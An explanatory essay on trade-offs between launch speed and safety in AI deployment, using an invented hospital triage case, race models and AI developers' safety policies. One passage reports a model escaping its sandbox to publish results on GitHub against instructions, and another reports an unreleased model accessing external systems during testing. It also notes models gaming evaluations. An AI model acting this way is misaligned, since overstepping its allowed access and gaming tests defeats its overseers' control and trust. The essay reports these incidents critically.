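# Speed, safety and client pressure in AI deployment, and the provider's duty to flag risks

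## The parties to an AI deployment and a case to follow

A company that supplies an AI system to another organisation often knows the most about how the system fails, because it built and tested it. The buyer sets the deadline. If the system goes live too early, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the purchase, such as a patient who gets wrong advice or a job applicant rejected by a screening tool. Ethics, contract law and regulation all bear on what the supplier owes to the buyer and to everyone else.

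The push to hurry comes from competitors and clients. Competitive pressure is the push to release a system before a rival does. Client pressure comes from the party paying for the system, who may want an earlier release date, fewer protections against harm, or both.

### The four parties

A provider is any company that supplies an AI model or system to another organisation. Some providers are model developers, which train the underlying model, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI with its GPT models. Others are application vendors, which build a product or custom system on top of a model, often one that someone else trained. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software trade group BSA, compares a model to an engine and a system to the whole car, including the steering wheel, seats and controls. The client, which EU law calls the deployer, buys the system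 and puts it to use. Affected people are those the system's outputs help or harm, and they usually have no part in the contract.

Real supply arrangements are more complicated than four parties in a row. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace links between about 9,700 organisations. Many firms hold several roles at once. OpenAI, for instance, is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of its own chatbot. The paper argues that responsibility for a system fragments when many organisations build and deploy it together. Its map is densest around the 36 large model providers where the search began, and public documents leave out private deals, so it would miss links such as an ordinary contract between a small vendor and a hospital.

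A model developer knows its model's general weaknesses from its own testing. It pays for the training and testing, and decides who gets access and on what terms. Those terms can bind parties far down the deployment chain. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists interpreting a person's symptoms for triage (sorting patients by how soon they need care) as a high-risk use. Anyone who puts Claude to such a use must have a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and must tell the recipient that AI produced it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit offering a tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid customers to automate high-stakes medical actions without human review.

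Model developers generally lack information about how other companies deploy their tools, as BSA points out, so they have little means of checking whether a nurse in a particular hospital reads the replies. Anthropic can, however, suspend a customer that it suspects of breaking its rules. In its advice to companies preparing a launch, Anthropic calls safety a shared responsibility and warns that its own protections are "not failsafe". Beyond the fixed requirements for high-risk uses, Anthropic's commercial terms, in a reseller's copy, make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit the purpose and where a human should review them.

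The application vendor, in the middle, knows what it changed in the model or built around it, and how the finished product scored in its own tests. It controls the design, including which messages the system may answer, when the system must hand over to a person, and what the system records. It pays for building and testing, often out of a price it agreed before starting either, in which case every extra week of testing reduces its margin. It usually cannot inspect the model's internals. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a vendor that must explain each of its product's predictions but has only limited access to the underlying models. The vendor has to build its explanations from those the upstream companies supply, and the result can become less reliable as the layers add up.

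Bargaining power also varies along the chain. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), infrastructure providers in hiring software depend very little on any single customer, while customers depend heavily on them. A vendor with only a few clients, by contrast, depends heavily on each one.

The client knows the setting. A hospital, for example, knows which patients write in, who works at night, and what a six-hour delay does to someone with chest pain. The client also controls the launch date, the staff around the system and the budget. It pays both the vendor and any employees a protection requires, so a protection that looks cheap to the vendor may look expensive to the client. The two parties' interests also differ. Norhashim (2026), reporting on a Singapore roundtable in *Responsibility for AI*, describes developers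 who may want to limit their liability and protect their intellectual property, and deployers who want to innovate and open new markets.

Affected people know their own symptoms, debts or work history, but usually little about the system. They can complain, or go elsewhere if there is an alternative. They pay nothing under the contract but bear the injury if the system fails. Some schemes leave them out. In BSA's paper, for example, the developer, integrator and deployer are all companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) includes them as "recipients", who experience the AI's action without having any part in producing it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, draws a finer distinction between operators and users, whose instructions the model should give weight to, and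 third parties, whose interests it should give weight to. A patient typing to a hospital's assistant is a user in that sense. If a father types on behalf of his feverish child, he is the user and the child, who would be harmed by a wrong answer, is a third party.

In principle the parties could pool what they know. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a client may never hear of a risk that arose further up the chain:

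- A supplier may keep the knowledge to itself, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality.
- A supplier may not know that it created a risk at all.
- The risk may come from the way components interact, and appear only in use. Suppose a model reads full messages well, but the hospital's web form cuts them off after 160 characters. Neither company, testing its own part, would see the problem.

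The provider "knows best" about only part of the risk. The vendor can estimate how often its assistant misreads an urgent message, and the hospital can estimate the consequences. BSA, which represents software companies, puts more weight on the hospital's role. It argues that the deployer is generally best placed to see how people use the system, organise human oversight and receive complaints. That seems right, but it is also a convenient argument for BSA's members, and the hospital would still not know what the vendor's tests found.

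### From contract to launch

Most deals follow roughly the same order, starting with the client and vendor agreeing on the task, the price and the date. How much the vendor learns at this stage depends on what it is selling. *Liability for AI in the supply chain*, an overview by the British law firm Farrer & Co, contrasts off-the-shelf systems with bespoke ones. A vendor selling a generic tool on standard terms is unlikely to know what a given buyer plans to do with it, while one adapting a system to a use the client has specified knows much more.

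The vendor then chooses a model, writes its instructions, connects it to the client's records and adds safeguards. A safeguard is a feature of the system, or of how people use it, that makes harm less likely or less severe. For example, a rule might send any message mentioning chest pain straight to a person.

Testing comes next, and the result can depend on the choice of test material. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well several AI tools could spot dangerous situations in patients' messages. One set-up used Claude Opus 4.7, a model that Anthropic has since replaced, with labelled examples to consult. It caught all 27 dangerous messages in a set of 41 scripted by physicians. The same set-up caught 36 of the 165 dangerous messages in a set of 2,000 real ones from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme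 for people on low incomes. The real messages were shorter and far more colloquial. A vendor that had tested only on the scripted set would have reported in good faith that the tool caught every dangerous message.

While the vendor fixes the problems found in testing, the client trains its staff and decides who will check what. Then both sides approve the launch. The provider's internal controls apply at this point. An internal control is a rule in the provider's own process that must be met before a system goes live, for example that no health product ships until a named clinician has signed the test report. Internal controls act on the provider's decision to run the system, unlike safeguards, which act on the system once it is running.

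Someone has to keep checking the outputs after launch. Farrer & Co ask whether the client tested the system beforehand, trained its people, and looked critically at the results once the system was running. The client and the provider may each assume that the other is checking. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?*, Nathan Olson of the consultancy Baker Tilly traces AI problems more often to "unclear ownership and human over-trust" than to the AI itself.

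The parties tend to fix the date in the contract, and the test results arrive months later, when the client has already planned around it.

### The hospital case

The case that follows is invented, but the problem behind it is real. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes an endocrinology division that receives hundreds of patient messages a week. Nurses there read every one before deciding where it should go, and the volume has led to backlogs and delayed replies. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* covers a study by a Californian medical group in which software sorted messages with 81% accuracy and doctors replied nearly 17 hours sooner. Such products are already on the market. Healthcare Digital's *A Guide to Anthropic's New AI Model for Healthcare Support* lists among the model's uses helping care teams with patients' messages and identifying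 what needs urgent action. The assistant in the invented case does more than sort messages for clinicians, because it also answers the patient.

In the invented case, a hospital group buys this assistant from an application vendor. The group gets 40,000 messages a month, 2,000 of them urgent, and its staff now answer 15 of the urgent ones too late.

In the vendor's tests, the assistant wrongly told 12 out of 1,000 urgent patients to wait. At that rate, with 2,000 urgent messages a month, it would wrongly tell about 24 patients a month to wait. The vendor calculates that if a nurse checked every message that might be urgent, the error rate would fall to 2 in 1,000, or about 4 patients a month. The nurse check would take four more weeks to put in place and would need staff time.

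| Arrangement | Errors per 1,000 urgent messages | Errors per month | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, as at present | 7.5 | 15 | In use |
| Assistant without nurse check | 12 | about 24 | Now |
| Assistant with nurse check | 2 | about 4 | In four weeks |

An "error" in the first row is a late answer from staff, and in the other two rows it is a wrong instruction to wait. Both count as errors in this case because each leaves an urgent patient without timely care.

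This assistant is good by the standard of published results. Basu and colleagues count misses per 1,000 messages of every kind. Converted to misses per 1,000 dangerous messages, their figures show that one of the two arrangements that met their target for use with clinician review, a screen, missed about 145. It also flagged 729 of every 1,000 incoming messages for a clinician to read. No tool or combination they tried was accurate enough to work without clinicians. The invented figures in this case are lower and rounder to keep the arithmetic easy. The case does not specify how many messages the nurse would have to read, but a rate like 729 in 1,000 would help explain why a hospital might worry about staff time.

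The model developer is also unnamed in the case, so its terms may or may not already require a clinician's review, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's would.

The hospital group wants to launch now. It does not want to pay for the nurse.

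## When speed and safety conflict

Speed and safety conflict when the expected harm added by an earlier launch exceeds the benefit it brings forward, and whoever insists on the earlier date is then giving up safety for speed. Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. When the benefit exceeds the added harm, launching early is the better course even though it does some harm, and a provider that holds back out of caution leaves people worse off.

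A bad process can also make a launch both slow and unsafe, and fixing it improves speed and safety together. Suppose the hospital group needs four weeks to set up the nurse check, and two of them are spent waiting for someone to approve the nurses' access to the system. Approving the access on the first day would bring the launch forward by two weeks. It would also cut the first month's missed urgent messages from 15 to about 9.5, because the assistant with a nurse check misses only about 4 a month. A delay is waste, rather than part of a real trade-off, if shortening it would not let more errors through. The wait for approval meets that test, but the time spent training the nurses probably doesn't.

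### The hospital's choice

Suppose the nurse check still takes four weeks after unnecessary delays are removed. Launching now would lead to 24 missed urgent messages in the first month, compared with 15 if the hospital waits. If the hospital adds the nurse check after that month either way, about 4 would be missed each month afterwards, so launching early would add nine missed messages in total.

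Over a year, the hospital's refusal to pay for the nurse matters far more than the launch date:

| Choice | First month | Each later month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then launch with nurse check | 15 | 4 | 59 |
| Launch now, add nurse check after a month | 24 | 4 | 68 |
| Never launch | 15 | 15 | 180 |
| Launch now, never add nurse check | 24 | 24 | 288 |

On these numbers, the hospital would do better never to launch the assistant than to run it unchecked. But it misses 11 more messages each month with staff alone than with the assistant and the nurse. A vendor that let four weeks stretch into four months would therefore add 33 missed messages, well over three times as many as launching early would add.

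Staff miss 15 urgent messages in 2,000, or 0.75%. The vendor measured 12 errors in 1,000 for the assistant, or 1.2%. At that rate, an unchecked assistant would do worse than the staff in the first month.

But the true error rate may be higher or lower than the 12 in 1,000 found in the test. If it were about 0.6%, a test of this size would still produce 12 or more errors roughly one time in forty. If it were about 2.1%, the test would produce 12 or fewer about as often. The range between those two rates is the 95% confidence interval. The break-even rate of 0.75% lies inside it, so the vendor has not yet shown that the unchecked assistant is worse than the staff, and further testing could change the decision.

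Suppose another week of testing covers 1,000 more messages, while staff go on handling the 500 urgent ones that arrive. If the assistant's true miss rate is 0.6%, the delay leads to an expected 0.75 more missed messages than deploying now. If the rate is 2.1%, the delay prevents an expected 6.75. The delay therefore does little harm even if the assistant turns out to be good.

The value of the results depends on what the parties would do without them. If the second batch also contains 12 errors, the total is 24 in 2,000, and the interval narrows to between about 0.77% and 1.8%, just above the break-even rate of 0.75%. That would give a hospital determined to launch a reason to stop. A hospital already willing to wait would gain much less from the results, because the combined rate would fall below 0.75% only if the second batch contained two errors or fewer, which almost never happens when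 the true rate is near 1.2%.

The vendor can learn more in the week by testing different messages. The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which test messages were drawn, and it assumes that those messages resemble what patients write. In the study by Basu and colleagues, a thousand more scripted messages would not have exposed the tool's failures on real ones. Testing on a few hundred of the hospital's own past messages, with known outcomes, might expose such failures. Testing can also reveal errors that the vendor can fix. If five of the 12 errors come from one misread abbreviation, fixing it would lower the measured error rate to 0.7%, slightly better than the staff's.

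### When one party gains and another is harmed

So far the comparison has counted only missed messages, which patients bear whichever way the hospital decides. The hospital's own gain is money. Suppose launching a month early saves it $60,000 in staff time, or about $6,700 for each of the nine extra missed messages. If a missed message does more than $6,700 of harm on average, the early launch is a net loss for the hospital and patients combined.

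The hospital bears only part of that harm. If it bears a tenth, through claims, complaints and extra treatment, launching early is a net loss for the hospital only when the average harm exceeds $67,000. If the average harm is between the two figures, a hospital that considers only its own costs will want to launch, even though people as a whole would be better off if it waited. In general, a party that receives a gain *B* and bears a share *s* of the harm *H* favours launching when *B* is greater than *sH*. For a vendor whose payment is due at launch, *s* may be even smaller.

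Some of the gain goes to patients, since the other 38,000 messages a month get quicker replies, and a fair count includes that benefit. But a patient whose chest pain the assistant misreads does not benefit from someone else's quick answer about a prescription. Even if the benefits outweigh the harms overall, it is still an open question whether the hospital may impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

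One possible way out is for the hospital to pay for the nurse from what the assistant saves. If the nurse costs $20,000 a month, a third of those savings could cover it. If the nurse also prevents 20 missed messages a month, the hospital pays $1,000 for each one prevented.

### The argument for releasing early

A provider or client in a hurry can argue that it will learn more from a month of real use than from a month of tests, which is a better reason than a deadline. OpenAI's version of this idea, iterative deployment, is to release systems early and in steps, learn from how people use them, and improve the next one. In its ten-year retrospective, OpenAI counts the strategy among its best decisions and describes it as the industry standard.

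The reasoning appears in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, and the company restated it after an incident in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Put together, and with the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Tests before release cannot anticipate everything a system will do.
2. Real use reveals failures that the tests missed.
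3. AI improves gradually, so lessons from one system carry over to the next.
4. A limited early release does little harm, and the provider can reverse it.
5. Someone notices the failures.
6. The provider fixes them before it widens access.

If all six hold, then, in OpenAI's words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), adds a social reason, arguing that society has to contend with each level of AI capability in turn and that this takes time. He also writes that OpenAI does not intend this approach to be its only safety strategy.

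There is good evidence that tests miss things. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. OpenAI's July 2026 post describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use under monitoring. The model behaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured. In one instance, it had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at that point.

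OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". That seems right, but the GitHub episode happened during an internal evaluation, on a public benchmark for training small language models. Longer and more realistic tests can evidently also find some of these failures, without anyone outside the company depending on the system.

The same episode casts doubt on the idea that lessons from one model carry over to the next. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praises the 2025 document overall but disputes several of its assumptions, including that progress is continuous. Ability may grow smoothly while behaviour changes abruptly. Observing a model that stops when it meets a barrier teaches its developer little about one that keeps trying for an hour. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later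 ones. For an application vendor, a good record with one model is therefore weak evidence about its replacement, even if the rest of the product stays the same.

#### Is the harm small and reversible?

OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission but could not take back the method, which other participants had already seen. Six later record-setting entries cite it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 built on it when another company was evaluating that model on the same benchmark. The method was a better way to train a small model, and its spread hurt no one.

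The hospital faces the same distinction in a worse form. When people defend an early launch by saying "we can always roll it back", they usually mean the software. The hospital can switch the assistant off in a minute, but it can't undo the harm to a patient whose heart attack went untreated for six hours.

OpenAI allows for exceptions in its 2025 document. It foresees models whose risks are unacceptable even given their benefits, and suggests restricting them to trusted users or controlled settings. It also says that a developer planning to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) should consider how a malicious party could modify them.

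Keeping a release small limits the harm, but it also slows learning. If the hospital gave the assistant 5% of its messages, about 100 urgent ones would reach it each month, and it would miss about one. The assistant would need ten months to receive as many urgent messages as the vendor has already tested.

#### Does anyone notice?

In OpenAI's case the users were its own staff, and people were watching. A patient wrongly told to wait may recover, go to another hospital, or die at home, and people may never connect any of these outcomes with the assistant's reply. To the vendor, the conversation appears to have ended normally.

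Spot checks would catch few of these mistakes. If the assistant correctly tells the senders of the other 38,000 messages that they can wait, its 24 mistakes make up only about one in 1,600 of such replies. A nurse who read 100 of those replies a week would find a mistake roughly once every four months, and by then the assistant would have made nearly a hundred. To learn from use, the hospital has to look for harm deliberately, for example by matching the assistant's replies against later emergency admissions.

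#### Does the provider act?

OpenAI paused access to the long-running model, turned the failures it had observed into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. It then replayed cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after this testing. This is the company's own account and the sample was small, but the order of events supports the argument.

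OpenAI went further in August, when it said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the level in its safety framework that calls for the strictest precautions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the tighter rules to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

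These are real sacrifices for a company under competitive pressure, but OpenAI could make them alone, before it had sold the models. A vendor whose assistant is live in a hospital needs the client's agreement to pause it, and by then the client may have reassigned the staff who used to read the messages.

The events of 2026 have also changed the argument. If a model can do damage during development, the provider cannot wait until release to start learning about it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, goes beyond release timing and supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI still deploys iteratively, but it now does more of the safety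 work before anyone outside the company has access.

#### Who has to prove what?

Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the 2025 document for a different reason. He argued that it subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

In the hospital case, the vendor's tests have not proved the unchecked assistant either better or worse than the staff, so the decision depends on which rule applies. The assistant goes live tomorrow under "launch unless someone proves it dangerous" and stays off under "hold until someone proves it safe". The first rule is reasonable when the likely harm is a clumsy sentence in a marketing email. It is hard to defend when the likely harm is an untreated emergency and the best estimate is already that the assistant would cause more harm.

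OpenAI's latest version doesn't support the hospital's plan either. Its July post pairs testing before release with limited access, close monitoring and the ability to pause. Sending all 40,000 messages a month to an unchecked assistant would be early deployment without the features that are supposed to make it safe.

### Do good controls speed delivery?

Some managers doubt that speed and safety conflict much. They say good controls make a team faster, because a team that catches faults early spends less time on repairs and can release more often. The usual source of evidence is DORA, a Google research programme that studies software teams. It distinguishes throughput, roughly how much working software a team delivers and how fast, from stability, which is how rarely its releases fail and need fixing.

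Speed and stability have diverged with the use of AI coding tools. In DORA's 2024 data, greater AI use was associated with lower throughput and lower stability. RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, reports that by 2025 it was associated with higher throughput but still with instability. By then, about 90% of respondents were using AI at work, for a median of two hours a day. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarizes the result as better throughput, often with reduced stability. Harvey was not surprised, telling TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and "then stability kind of comes second".

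The strongest research support for the managers' view concerns differences between organisations. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It describes AI as an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of high-performing organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. If so, faster coding can speed up delivery for teams with sound testing, but mostly leads teams without it to release faults sooner.

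A survey of this kind cannot establish that controls cause speed. Well-run companies may have both good controls and fast delivery because they have more money or better engineers, and deadline pressure may lead a team both to adopt AI and to skip tests. Results are also hard to compare across years. RedMonk notes that the 2025 edition replaced DORA's old ranking of teams from low to elite with seven archetypes based on eight measures, including friction and burnout.

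Newer figures are more dramatic but less reliable. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a personal blog post, cites a 2026 DORA report on the return from AI investment and gives a 242% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) and a nearly 60% rise in monthly incidents. If both numbers described the same teams, they would be making less than half as many changes as before, which does not fit with faster delivery. The numbers probably come from different samples or averages, so combining them would be misleading.

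The blog's other figure is easier to interpret. In the report's model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after teams adopt AI. The number of failures rises more steeply because teams also make more changes. If a team went from 100 changes a month to 150, its monthly failures would rise from 5 to 9.

DORA's measures also leave out most of what matters to the hospital's patients. A release counts as stable if it needs no urgent repair. An assistant could run for a year without an outage and still, every other week, tell someone with chest pain to wait.

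Good controls are most likely to speed delivery when a provider can reuse them. The hospital's vendor might spend three weeks building a test set from real patient messages. If that set saves a week on every later launch, the vendor recovers the time by its fourth client, but the first hospital still gets its safer assistant three weeks later than it wanted.

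## Competition between AI developers

A model developer deciding whether to test for another month has to guess what its rivals will do in that time. If it expects them to release first, it may test for only two weeks, and its rivals may cut their own testing for the same reason. Developers that all value safety can therefore end up taking less care than any of them would like.

### The race model

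Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out the mechanism mathematically. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, but their model can describe other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It has these rules:

- Each developer has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a ceiling μ (mu), with every value equally likely.
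- Each developer chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins the race.
- The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At 0 a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

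The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters relative to skipping precautions. Abandoning every precaution gains a developer one point, which is a small advantage when capabilities range from 0 to 10 but enough to decide the race when they range from 0 to 0.1.

The model's prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone.

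### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers compete with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and the winner's system always works, so each has an expected value of 0.5.

If one developer cuts its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59.5%. Its system then works only 90% of the time, but 0.595 × 0.9 is about 0.536, which is still better than the 0.5 it had before. The rival has the same reason to cut, and after that both have a reason to cut further.

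The two developers stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5, where each has an expected value of 0.25. If one developer alone cut its level to 0.4, its expected value would fall to 0.238, and if it raised its level to 0.6, the value would fall to 0.243. At 0.5, the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither developer is more likely to win than it was at the start, and each has half its original chance of building a working system. Both would prefer to return to complete safety, but neither gains by raising its safety level alone.

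The general result for *n* developers comes from comparing what one of them gains and loses by lowering its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times *e*. But it would already have won one time in *n*, and in those cases it now has an extra ε chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when the safety level is μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the result is complete safety.

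The safety level a developer chooses depends on what it knows about its own and its rivals' capabilities. If each developer knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at that capability divided by (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker developers take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest developer always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better to drop its own precautions and overtake it. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

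The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, with enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same as first row, with μ doubled | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same as first row, with five developers | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Real developers publish benchmark scores with their releases, so the last column is probably closest to their situation.

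A developer can feel enmity towards a rival without malice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes as Anthropic's chief executive that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. In the model, this view corresponds to a high level of enmity (*e*) towards those states, which makes a developer less careful however good its reasons are.

The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend heavily on the assumption that one winner takes everything. Several AI companies now sell competing products, and the runner-up still has customers. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. Some do, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Other precautions have little effect on speed, and good controls can save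 a team time later. Finally, the model leaves out regulators, lawsuits and repeat customers, all of which give a company reasons to be careful.

The model is too optimistic in other ways. In the model, developers lose everything they hoped to gain if a disaster occurs, while in the hospital case most of the harm falls on patients. The model also includes only the risk from the winner's system, although a runner-up can release a dangerous one too.

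### An experiment with human players

The model assumes that developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a similar race to see how they would behave. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time at some stage or failed a comprehension test.

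Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose "safe" or "unsafe" development at the same time, after seeing each other's past choices, earnings and position. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. The participant also earned points in each round:

| Participant's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
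|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only winning or tied players then risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

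Players had a strong temptation to choose unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, this carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player's expected earnings rise to about 99 points. But if both choose unsafe in every round, each can expect about 7 points.

Participants chose unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in the other two. This was reasonable in the 10% group, since two players who always chose unsafe would each expect about 61 points, slightly more than two who always chose safe. In the 90% group, choosing unsafe so often lowered the players' expected scores.

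Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. People were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and those who took bigger risks in a separate gambling task did not choose the unsafe option more often. The 10% group chose the unsafe option more often than the other two groups. But the researchers added that group later, and 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group, so the level of risk was not the only difference between the groups.

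The finding about falling behind came from exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing unsafe. This result is barely significant when the analysis accounts for the player's first choice (*p* = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler version of the analysis, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

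A rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafe. In an analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, even this odds ratio falls to about 1.3 and just misses statistical significance. Some pairs may have been more reckless throughout, which would make the players look as if they were copying each other.

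To explain the pattern, the researchers modelled a population with four strategies. One strategy starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. It was the only equilibrium strategy when the maximum risk was 90%, but the strategies that started unsafe did better at the lower risk levels.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about companies. Every participant had a rival, so the results don't show whether people would have been more careful without one. The players bore all the risk they created, which companies rarely do. They were also individuals playing for a few pounds, without a board, a legal department or a reputation to protect. The experiment does offer tentative evidence that people in a race pay more attention to what a rival has just done than to how large their own risk is.

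### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then change their ratings.

"Competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tying for first place with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if organisations carry on as they are, and at 7% if they take practical, cost-effective precautions. This drop was one of the largest for any risk. The experts may think this problem is comparatively easy to reduce, although Saeri and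 colleagues point out that larger drops are also possible when the starting estimate is high.

The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A severe financial shock would qualify, so the 16.6% estimate covers more than mass death. Competition also causes other harms on the list. If a developer rushed out a model and criminals used it for a devastating cyberattack, an expert could count the result under competition or under the other harm. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, competition was not among the five most common answers. Han, who co-designed the race experiment, is one of the study's many co-authors, so the two sources are not fully independent.

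Saeri and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as a collective action problem. A developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the full competitive loss, while most of the benefit goes to society. The second International AI Safety Report also lists market failure among the obstacles to managing AI risks, because competition rewards speed and developers do not bear all the harm their systems cause.

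### How rivals enter the developers' own policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is an example of how this problem can change a company's promises. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version in September 2023 committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

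Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July and still the newest version listed as of 2 December, justifies the change on the grounds that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

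The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, Anthropic says the industry should be able to argue strongly that the models will not make attackers significantly more likely to succeed, even if attackers steal one. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early. It says it cannot commit alone to the industry-wide standard.

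Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
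| A competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

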